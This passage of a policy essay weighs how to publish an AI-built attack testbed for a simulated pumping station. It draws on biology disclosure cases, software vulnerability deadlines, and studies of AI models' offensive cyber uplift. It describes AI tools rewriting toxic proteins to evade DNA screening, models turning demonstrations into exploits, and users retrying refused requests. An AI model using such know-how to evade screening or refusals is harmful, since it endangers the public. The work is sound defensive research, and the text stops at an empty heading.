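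### A missing gene sequence, 2013

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported what looked like the first new botulinum toxin in over 40 years. The toxin came from a bacterium found in a sick baby, and the antitoxin the team tried did not neutralise it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its usual rule and let the team withhold the toxin's gene sequence until an effective antitoxin existed.

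The department told reporters that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) found that withholding it had been Arnon's idea, and the department corrected its statement. The journal's editors had expected him to share the data with reputable scientists, but two botulinum specialists asked for the sequence or the strain and got neither. They said they could not tell whether the toxin was new. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011 to test the national antitoxin stock against it, and received it in January 2014.

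In June 2015 researchers from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin reported that the stockpiled antitoxin blocked the toxin completely, and that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. Their lead author, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, that Arnon's team might have used an older, weaker antitoxin, though this was a guess. Government scientists had already published the sequence in December 2014, 11 months after the CDC received the strain, when the agency's early results suggested that it was safe to do so. At that pace, testing that began in 2011 would have finished before Arnon's papers appeared, and there might have been no reason to withhold anything.

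Paul Keim, a former chair of the federal advisory board, thought the journal was right to redact the papers but wrong to leave the sequence with its discoverers. He proposed that a third party with no stake in the research hold such data, or that a sunset clause require its release after a set time. One of the journal's reviewers had suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing everything.

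A testbed team would make the equivalent mistake if it withheld the exploit for the pumping station's computer 7 from everyone, including the software's maker. Nobody outside the team could then find out whether an existing update already blocks it. Arnon also worried that anyone could demand the sequence under California's public-records law, and his team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information. A public university should check whether the law allows it to keep exploits or logs confidential before promising to do so.

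### Horsepox, 2017–2018

David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. They used private money and gave vaccine development as a purpose. By August 2017, when the work was already public knowledge, two leading journals had rejected their paper, according to Defense One's *It’s Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017). *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018.

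The publisher, PLOS, had first sent the manuscript to a committee of editors and outside experts. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) quotes the committee's unanimous conclusion that the benefits outweighed the risks, because the paper used known methods and gave no new information that specifically enabled someone to make smallpox. Other scientists disagreed. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the World Health Organization on smallpox research, said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do.

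By then the committee could affect only the details. The researchers, Noyce and Evans (2018), write in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that they took the work as a sign that probably no virus is beyond the reach of synthetic biology, and anyone who followed the news had learned that months earlier. Canada's rules on dual-use research applied regardless of funding source but left the assessment to the researchers' own institution, according to ContagionLive's *Mail-Ordering Your Way to Horsepox*. A policy case study from Pandora Report (2024) concludes that in the United States the biosecurity rules as written would not have applied, though biosafety review probably would have picked up the project.

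Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether this was a case of the "unilateralist's curse", in which one person who misjudges the risk decides for everyone. Suppose 100 teams could each do work that shouldn't be done, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Journals have the same problem on a smaller scale, since authors can keep submitting until one accepts. Testbeds have it too, since any group able to build an executor can post it.

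In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) argues for peer review before anyone does the experiment. He suggests trying it first in fields where one person could release something that spreads by itself.

### AI-designed proteins, 2023–2025

Companies that make custom DNA screen their orders to avoid supplying genes for dangerous toxins or viruses. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that freely available AI design tools could rewrite toxic proteins so that the screening missed them. They treated the discovery like a software vulnerability and told the people who could fix it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, describes the problem and the fixes. The evidence that the rewritten proteins would still be toxic comes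 only from computer predictions.

According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the updated screening programs each missed only a few percent of the dangerous sequences, while the old ones had missed hundreds. Bruce Wittmann recalls in Microsoft Research's podcast on the project that the main screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team wrote a first paper within a month, then spent 18 months to two years deciding what to publish. Some advisers urged full openness and others near-total secrecy.

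A preprint in December 2024 left out a good deal of detail. Peer reviewers at *Science* asked for some of it, and the final paper restored much of what was missing. For each item, the researchers had asked how much easier it would make an attacker's work, given the tools already available. They sorted the details still withheld into three tiers, which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds. The right-hand column adds a rough equivalent for the pumping station.

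| Tier | What it adds for an attacker | Equivalent in a testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten protein sequences | Saves setting up the design tools | Attack inputs from successful runs |
| Sequences with a record of which ones screening caught | Shows which would get past the checks | Attacks marked by whether the detector noticed them |
| The complete code | Makes new sequences on demand | Executors and the agent that directs them |

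An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says the process is to assume that most applicants should get access and look for reasons to exclude someone. People without an institution can explain why they have none. Anyone refused receives the reasons and can contest them. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

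Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a long-term arrangement in which IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes, and an endowment from the project's organisers pays for the work. These provisions address two of the problems with hosted testbeds, that the host may run out of money and that secrecy may outlast its purpose.

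How well the scheme works is still unknown. Alexanian called it a pilot and asked people to report problems, but more than a year later IBBIS does not appear to have published how many people applied, how many it refused or how long they waited. There is also no sign that an independent group has used the restricted files to repeat the study. The scheme is good evidence that a leading journal will accept tiered access, but it does not yet provide evidence that the tiers keep anything from attackers. An approved user can still copy a file, as with any gated release.

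### American rules since the 2025 order

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement for the federal policy on dual-use research, one day before a 2024 version was to take effect. The White House had 120 days to produce it. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than a year after the order.

It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work on a biological agent that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful, making it spread more easily, and recreating an extinct one. An agency can fund a project that only might produce such an outcome once a new independent board has confirmed that the project falls outside the ban. The board should answer within 90 days where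 practicable, or 30 in urgent cases. The policy also bars federal money for research in countries of concern, and an institution that makes a false declaration can lose up to five years of life-science funding.

The policy is mild on publication. Journals "could consider" stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work, and authors describe their precautions if a journal asks. Purely computational research is exempt, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a listed foreign entity. Plans to make such an agent in a laboratory are covered. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor the use of AI in this field but not ban it.

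The policy would probably have denied federal money to the H5N1 experiments but would have done little about the other three cases. Arnon's team found its toxin in nature and did not enhance anything. Evans and Noyce had private funding and worked in Canada. The protein study took place entirely on computers. The researchers, their institutions and the journals would still have made the publication decisions in those three cases. The policy's drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research, whoever pays for it, would take new legislation.

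### Five differences from testbeds

| | Biology | Testbeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Nothing for papers and sequences; live samples need permits and shipping | Nothing for nearly everything |
| Laboratory skill | High, even with full instructions | Little for working software, more for adapting it to a new target |
| Ability to patch | Weeks for screening software, often years for vaccines and drugs | Often an update, though old plant equipment may never get one |
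| Obsolescence | Decades, because organisms change slowly | Months or years |
| Reviewer before publication | Often a funder, an institution and a journal | Often nobody with the power to stop a release |

The need for skill makes it safer to publish a biological method than the table's first row suggests. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall argue in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* that such work would stay technically challenging even after publication, which keeps it out of some attackers' reach. Somebody must also make a protein or virus before anyone can do harm with it, and DNA companies can refuse an order. Software has no equivalent physical checkpoint. The nearest is a model vendor that blocks dangerous requests, which attackers can avoid by using downloadable models.

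This is a reason not to borrow the PLOS committee's argument for testbeds. Readers of a biology paper that combines known methods still have to do all of the laboratory work, while anyone can run a program that combines them. Incalmo, for example, used only known vulnerabilities, yet its executors still helped a great deal. The protein researchers handled this better. They built their code from open-source tools but restricted it because having it ready-made would save an attacker time. A testbed's publisher should likewise ask how many hours a file would save an attacker, and not rely only on the techniques being public.

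Because users can patch software flaws, the case for early release is stronger for testbeds than for biology, where nobody can update the human immune system. Biologists sometimes have a partial substitute for a patch, such as the botulinum antitoxin that was already in storage or the software that the screening companies could change. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, point out that several screening tools tend to share the same flaw, so one disclosure has to reach many developers. A flaw in an industrial protocol raises the same difficulty. For equipment that will never be updated, the long timescales of biology are the better guide.

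Access restrictions can be shorter for material that will soon be obsolete. IBBIS has money to guard its files indefinitely, which suits a toxin because it will stay poisonous. Keim's sunset clause is a better fit for an exploit that a free model will soon be able to write. Under that clause, each withheld file becomes public on a set date unless somebody gives a reason to extend the restriction. Even the protein tools aged quickly. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies involved, noted that they were two years old when the paper came out, and he wanted the study repeated every six months.

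An outside custodian would also work for testbeds, perhaps more easily than in biology, because it would have no live samples to store or ship. The custodian can be a second university or a professional society, provided it doesn't compete with the applicants. It should give the material to defenders first. For the pumping station, the order would be the software's maker, then utilities that use the same program, then researchers who want to check the scores. When the discoverer alone decides who gets the material, defenders may have to wait, as the CDC did for Arnon's strain.

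Early review may be the most useful practice, because few people look at a testbed before its code goes online. Two of the 2013 funding conditions apply well to testbeds. Reviewers can ask whether a less dangerous design would answer the same question, and whether the threat would arise without the research. The pumping station's designers might then use a generic plant from the start, instead of copying a real utility and having to guard the copy. They might also decide not to train an agent to find a way of damaging pumps that no attacker is known to have considered. Two colleagues from another department could hold this discussion in an afternoon, though some security researchers want a formal board for it.

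### The objection from biology's record

Biology's reviewers were slow and often disagreed, which is a reason to doubt that anyone should copy them. The H5N1 board reversed itself within four months. Two journals rejected the horsepox paper and a third accepted it. Arturo Casadevall, a journal editor who also sat on the federal board, told NPR in 2014 that editors were handling such papers ad hoc and lacked the expertise. National policy has been no steadier. The 2024 rules never took effect, and their replacement arrived about ten months late. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the government, told Reason in 2025 that there was no practical reason for missing the deadline.

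Delay does more harm to a testbed than to a virology paper. The protein project's eighteen months of deliberation lasted three times as long as downloadable models took to make their rapid progress on ExploitGym in 2026. A committee working at that pace might finish after the exploit had become easy to reproduce, and researchers would have gone without it in the meantime.

But much of the delay in biology came from having to invent a procedure during a dispute. The H5N1 board recommended restricted access before anyone had worked out how to provide it, and the protein team spent most of its time designing a scheme that others can now adapt. No one has yet tested whether the next team will be faster. Inconsistency is harder to remove, because experts who had read the same manuscript still split 12 to 6. If a committee writes down its reasons, later committees can at least see why it decided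 as it did. IBBIS already gives written reasons to the applicants it refuses.

A publisher can also release the rest of a work while the sensitive part is under review. Both H5N1 papers were held back in full while the board considered a few passages, but the botulinum papers appeared promptly with one item left out, so doctors learned of the toxin at once. Similarly, a publisher can release the pumping station's simulator, scorer and defensive executors before the committee rules on the exploit. If the ruling takes six months, other groups can use that time to train and compare defenders.

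## What software exploit disclosure shows

Most security researchers who find a software flaw tell the software's maker privately and set a date for publishing it. They rarely ask a committee when to publish. Economists have studied how makers respond to these deadlines. In 2026 the system came under strain because AI models found flaws faster than people could fix them.

### Three positions on a new flaw

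Suppose the pumping station's researchers have found the previously unknown flaw in the remote-access program on computer 7. They could keep it secret, publish it immediately, or tell the program's maker and publish later.

Keeping a software flaw secret denies attackers a description of it, but this protects users only if no attacker finds the flaw independently. Secrecy also gives the software's maker little reason to hurry a fix. Google's Project Zero team looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. For over a decade before the team existed, its researchers let makers choose when flaws would be published. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019).

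Supporters of full disclosure, the immediate publication of a software flaw, say that it lets users protect themselves, for example by switching the program off, and shames the maker into a quick fix. But attackers can exploit the flaw before many users are able to protect themselves.

Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is the compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and software makers, thinks secrecy tends to lead to full disclosure. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that people who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have to go public to force a fix.

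### A disclosure day by day

The pumping station's researchers could ask CERT/CC to coordinate, or report the flaw themselves under Project Zero's rules.

| Day | Through CERT/CC | Under Project Zero's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researchers submit a report, and CERT/CC decides whether to take the case | The researchers send the maker a detailed description |
| 1–7 | CERT/CC contacts the maker | The researchers announce the maker, product and deadline, but not the flaw |
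| 8–44 | CERT/CC may warn others who can help, including utilities at risk | The researchers help with the fix and tell no third parties |
| 45 | CERT/CC publishes a note, with or without a fix | The maker still has 45 days |
| 90 | The flaw is already public | The researchers publish their report, with or without a fix |

CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the 45 days begin with the first attempt to contact the maker, so a maker can't delay publication by ignoring email. Project Zero began its early announcements as a trial, which Willis (2025) described as a way to help companies that build other firms' software into their own products.

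Both organisations make exceptions. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. Project Zero has occasionally extended its deadline, for example to 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

CERT/CC seems the better choice for the pumping station because it can warn other utilities early. Project Zero does not give such early warnings by default because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes.

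Until November 2026, Project Zero waited 30 days after a fix before publishing the details of a flaw, to give users time to install the fix. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that in every ordinary case Project Zero would now publish 90 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Users therefore have 70 days to install a fix issued on day 20 before the details appear, instead of 30, but only 5 days if the fix is issued on day 85.

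### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2008 paper by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, uses an economic model to explain why software makers delay fixes. A maker pays for the fix but bears only part of its customers' losses from attacks, so it typically releases the fix later than is best for society. A shorter disclosure deadline can bring the release forward. In the model, more time doesn't always produce a better fix.

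*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, published in 2010 by Arora, Telang and two colleagues, used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of finishing a fix each day, the median fix would take about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, it would take about 27 days.

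Some of this effect could be coincidence. Researchers may feel free to publish when they know a fix is nearly ready, which would make publication look more effective than it is. Some may instead publish out of frustration with a slow software maker, which would make it look less effective.

Project Zero reports that one maker responded 40% faster over seven years of deadlines and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero had no comparison group, so other causes could explain part of these changes. The evidence overall makes it fairly likely that deadlines work, at least on makers that can issue a fix.

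### Descriptions, demonstrations and ready-made tools

A researcher can publish a description of a flaw, a demonstration that triggers it, or a tool that uses it to break into a computer. The demonstration, usually called a proof of concept, may only crash the program.

Project Zero publishes demonstrations of software flaws and argues that attackers would nearly always need substantial further work to use them. It usually reveals only one of the several flaws that a complete attack requires. Defenders can use a demonstration to decide which updates are urgent and to check that a protective measure works.

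AI models have since reduced the work needed to turn a demonstration into an attack. Cheng and colleagues describe a test in which models had to develop 41 already fixed flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working exploits. Anthropic's Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing with 21 of them. Publishers can therefore rely much less on the difficulty of this step to limit misuse.

Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, is designed to make exploits easy to use. It stores them in a standard form, so a user can select one, enter a target and choose what to run after breaking in. Its supporters say that skilled attackers have such exploits anyway, and that administrators need a safe way to prove that a server is vulnerable. Critics reply that it does the hardest part of the work for unskilled attackers.

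The case of BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop service, offers evidence both for and against publishing exploits. Microsoft issued a fix in May 2019. Metasploit's developers released an exploit in September, but made users enter details of the target by hand, which hindered mass attacks. By early November, about two months later, someone had adapted the code to install cryptocurrency-mining software on computers that still lacked the fix. However, the attacks often just crashed the machines, and administrators had had almost four months to update before the exploit was released.

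In 2020 Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer traced attackers' use of 129 open-source offensive tools. Criminals and government-backed groups used them widely, but seldom adopted the ones that took real expertise to operate. Litvak suggested that developers who publish anyway should include unusual default values that defenders can detect. A testbed's publisher could do this with its executors with almost no effect on research. It might help defenders catch careless attackers, though skilled ones would change the values.

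Happe and colleagues point out that although Metasploit gave more people access to exploits, it was limited to a fixed collection and relied on a user to choose each target. An autonomous attack agent may have neither limit, so Metasploit's record only weakly supports releasing one.

### Whether publication causes attacks

Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar studied how disclosing and fixing flaws affects attacks in 2006, using honeypots, computers that researchers leave exposed to record attacks. On average, flaws that were public and fixed drew more attacks than flaws that were secret, or public but unfixed. Releasing a fix for a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. This is consistent with attackers learning from the fix itself, although honeypots mostly record indiscriminate attacks and can miss careful ones.

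In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş looked for attacks on software flaws that had not yet been disclosed. They searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that antivirus companies had identified only later. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, attacks on these flaws multiplied, in the most extreme case by a factor of about 100,000.

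Both supporters and opponents of disclosure can cite the study, because secrecy had failed to protect the early victims but publication brought in many more attackers. The study is weak evidence about typical flaws, because the researchers selected flaws that attackers already knew about.

Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined about 76,000 software flaws from 2009 to 2018 in a study presented in 2019. Attackers had used about 5.5% of them, and only about half of those had exploit code on public websites, so many attackers evidently don't need public code. The half with public code is hard to interpret, because a flaw in a popular program attracts both researchers and criminals, and each group may write an exploit independently. Security companies also write detection rules from published code, so attacks that had already begun may be detected only after publication.

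Recognisable code is better evidence of cause than dates are, as with BlueKeep. This is a reason to give released testbed executors the kind of unusual values Litvak recommended, because those values would also help researchers measure misuse.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

A disclosure deadline relies on attackers probably not finding the flaw before the maker fixes it. If attackers have a 1% chance of finding it each month, the risk over three months is about 3%. At 20% a month, the three-month risk is 49%, and a one-month deadline would reduce it to 20%. These rates are invented, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different finders increasingly discover the same flaws, and gives this as a reason for changing the company's rules.

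| Organisation | Previous deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, with details 30 days after a fix | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days, with details 45 days after a fix | From January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with details 30 days after a fix |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | No change |

The two companies disagree about whether to wait after a fix before publishing details of the flaw. Silvanovich argues that the wait has lost its purpose because attackers can work out a flaw from the fix almost immediately. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a case in which the model built a working attack on Linux from already fixed flaws in under a day, for less than $2,000. Anthropic keeps a 30-day wait, which still makes sense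 against attackers who lack such a model, though there will be fewer of them each month.

Anthropic gives software makers less time to fix serious flaws, while Project Zero ignores severity because it doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Anthropic's approach prioritizes the most harmful flaws but requires people to agree on how severe each flaw is.

Makers may not be able to keep up. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 107 reports from 2026, with dates, as of 3 November. Counting only reports old enough to judge gives these results:

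| Deadline | Reports old enough to judge | Resolved in time |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 46 | 37 (80%) |
| 60 days | 74 | 32 (43%) |
| 30 days | 84 | 18 (21%) |

If software makers worked no faster than they did under the 90-day deadline, a 30-day deadline would expose almost four in five of these flaws before they were fixed. Some makers would have worked faster under a shorter deadline, however. Project Zero is phasing in the change because makers warned that an impossible deadline could lead them to stop trying. CERT/CC is more sceptical, writing in its policy that going below 45 days "won't realistically help the problem".

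Some volunteers who maintain open-source software doubt that confidential reporting is still worthwhile. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found by AI, and to handle all such flaws in public. In the same discussion, Ruano Rincón (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who releases fixes promptly but removes unnecessary details from the accompanying notes. If Silvanovich is right, leaving out those details gains little time.

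### Limited access and the shortage of reviewers

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. The initial partners, about 50 in all, had found more than 10,000 flaws by June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a verified total of at least 129,000 by October.

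Finding the flaws was the easy part. Anthropic separately searches open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures up to 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

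Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws, though many reports were recent. VulnCheck, a security company, reports only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It appears to have counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, which may not yet include every fix.

Human review is the bottleneck in handling vulnerability reports, and maintainers do much of it unpaid. Happe and colleagues describe how the project behind curl, a data transfer program used by billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reports in early 2026 after a flood of false ones. The reports then improved so much that curl's founder was spending hours a day on good ones. A testbed that encourages agents to search current software could add to this work. Its publisher should budget for checking each finding and agree with maintainers on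 how many reports they can handle. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* requires such an agreement for large batches.

Limited access can also keep warnings from people who need them. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic objecting to contracts that could prevent Glasswing's partners from warning others about urgent risks. If a testbed host makes researchers sign a confidentiality agreement, the agreement should allow such warnings.

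### Hashes as proof of a withheld finding

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found, so outsiders couldn't check most of the company's claims. Carlini and colleagues published hashes of some of the withheld reports and exploits, so that when Anthropic releases a file, anyone can confirm that it is the one the company held in April.

By November, Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws had 7,349 entries. Each entry at first shows only a hash and a date. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the hash covers a document with the project's name, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a second hash of the demonstration. Anthropic adds the severity to the entry once it has told the maintainer, and the project's name after the deadline.

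A hash does not prove that the hidden file contains a real finding, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the file could be empty. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so a sceptic would need an independently saved copy of the ledger to check when a hash was published. A dishonest publisher could also post hashes of many doubtful findings and reveal only the good ones. Anthropic reduces this risk by leaving withdrawn entries in the ledger, where VulnCheck counted 419.

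Publishing a file's hash also does not force anyone to reveal the file. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity of VulnCheck found that Anthropic had not revealed ten entries that were past the 90-day deadline. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it had overdue reports on serious flaws and gave maintainers another 30 days.

If the pumping station's researchers publish a hash of a withheld file whose contents are short or predictable, they should first add a long random number to the file. If they hashed only the name of the vulnerable program, for example, anyone could hash a list of likely names and find the match in seconds.

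### Testbed parts that nobody can patch

The flaw on computer 7 suits a deadline because it has a maker who can fix it. Other parts of a testbed may not.

A general attack agent exploits whatever weaknesses it finds, so its developers can't notify every possible victim. Happe and colleagues call ordinary disclosure "practically infeasible" for such agents. Developers can still give security companies a copy a few weeks before release so they can write detection rules. Those rules would catch people who run the agent unchanged, but probably not those who modify it or give it a better model.

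A control policy, the trained program that decides how to run the pumps, may cause an overflow using only commands that the controller is supposed to accept. No software update would remove the danger without also removing normal functions. The remedy may be a float switch, wired directly to the inlet valve, that shuts off the water whatever the controller does. A utility might need a year to pay for and install the switch, so a 90-day disclosure deadline would be far too short. The researchers would also have to notify every utility with a similar plant, and if the testbed modeled a generic plant, they would have nobody to notify.

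A flaw in an old industrial controller may never be fixed, because the maker no longer exists or because operators can't stop the equipment it runs to install an update. CERT/CC and Anthropic both allow more time for difficult fixes, but that doesn't help if no fix is coming. Operators can still protect the controller by disconnecting it from the office network. Researchers who find such a flaw could set a deadline for publishing a warning with that advice, and keep the demonstration and the working exploit private until operators have replaced most of the affected controllers.

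## Judging a release before publication

Researchers can use a disclosure deadline to decide when to publish a flaw that somebody can fix. For the rest of a testbed, the publisher has to estimate the operational uplift before release. Researchers have estimated uplift from AI models by comparing people who have a tool with people who don't, and by asking experts how much work an attacker would still have to do. A publisher could use either method.

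### A trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to run a randomised trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that led to a complete attack.

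Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

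A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₀ to p₁, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

people. If 10% of novices would succeed without help, detecting an 18-point rise takes 71 novices in each group, and detecting a 5-point rise takes about 680. RAND had about 78 people of all skill levels in each group.

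AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this early help "onboarding" because it gave people enough skill and motivation to carry on. A testbed's tutorial and one-command installer might help an amateur attacker in the same way. Half of the participants with AI also had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times. Downloaded attack software has no such refusals, so it could help more than these models did.

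The trial's main result was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. In the original trial, people had eight hours and did the work themselves with advice from a chatbot.

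### How much work a file leaves to do

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests AI models on analysing, demonstrating and exploiting each of 430 known flaws. Three security experts rated how close a minimal demonstration of each flaw would bring an attacker to real misuse.

| Level | What the demonstration achieves | Who could finish the attack |
|---|---|---|
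| 1 | Shows that the flaw exists, for example by crashing the program | An expert exploit developer |
| 2 | Gives limited control, such as a small overwrite of memory | A seasoned vulnerability researcher |
| 3 | Gives a dangerous capability, such as access to internal services | An experienced offensive security engineer |
| 4 | Achieves the attacker's aim, or needs only a changed setting | A competent engineer, or even a basic operator |

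Any two experts chose the same level 52.5% of the time, but they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a demonstration belonged in the lower two levels or the upper two. The score is therefore better for sorting files roughly than for ranking them precisely.

To test the score, the researchers had two downloadable models write full exploits, with and without a working demonstration to start from.

| Model and level of demonstration | Exploits without it | Exploits with it |
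|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, level 3 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro, level 3 | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, level 4 | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro, level 4 | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

Both models also needed far less computation when they had a demonstration at level 3 or 4. Saebo and colleagues saw a jump in usefulness between levels 2 and 3 and set their boundary between safe and risky requests there.

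The score measures the work an attacker still has to do, but uplift depends on how much work the file saves. Without any demonstration, the two models succeeded in 36 of 54 attempts at level 4. A level 4 file for an easy flaw might save an attacker ten minutes, while a level 1 file could save months if it reveals a flaw that nobody else has found. A publisher therefore needs to estimate both the file's level and how long it would take to produce from scratch.

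### Why success on a test is not the same as risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that a risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and estimates the consequences. A benchmark identifies the hazard but only partly addresses how often it will occur. As a warning, they cite research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The founding paper had more than 18,000 citations by 2025, but they knew of no documented case of attackers using the main technique to harm a working system.

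Researchers can also test the wrong task. Many studies measured how fluently language models write fraudulent emails, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose to find the most gullible victims. The pumping-station testbed could have a similar problem. It scores attackers on whether they overflow the tank, but a criminal who wants a ransom may only need to lock the operators out of their screens.

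### What a trial of a testbed release would look like

RAND and the CyberDualEval team set out to measure help from AI models, and nobody appears to have run a comparable trial of a testbed release. The experiment with and without demonstrations is the closest model for one. For the pumping station, the researchers could compare three conditions:

| Condition | What the attacking side receives |
|---|---|
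| Baseline | Current public attack frameworks, industrial toolkits and a good downloadable model |
| Planned release | The same, plus the files that the team wants to publish |
| Full release | The same, plus everything the team has built |

The target would be a private plant with a different layout from the published one, on a closed network and with a person defending it. Sperisen and colleagues recommend active defenders because agents now solve passive challenges too easily. The researchers would record successes, hours of human work, model fees and how soon the defender noticed the attack. Each run needs a fresh copy of the target, since one of RAND's agents used progress left behind by a different model.

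Most of the runs could use agents instead of people. Three conditions with 71 runs each make 213 runs, which would cost about $2,100 at an assumed $10 a run. A few human participants could then show whether the agents' results carry over to people. The team has to do all this before publication, because afterwards the baseline group's model may have been trained on the release.

A trial can provide estimates of the probability of success and the hours per attempt, but not of how many people would want to attack a pumping station, which was already among the most uncertain numbers in Murray and colleagues' models.

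### The baseline in late 2026

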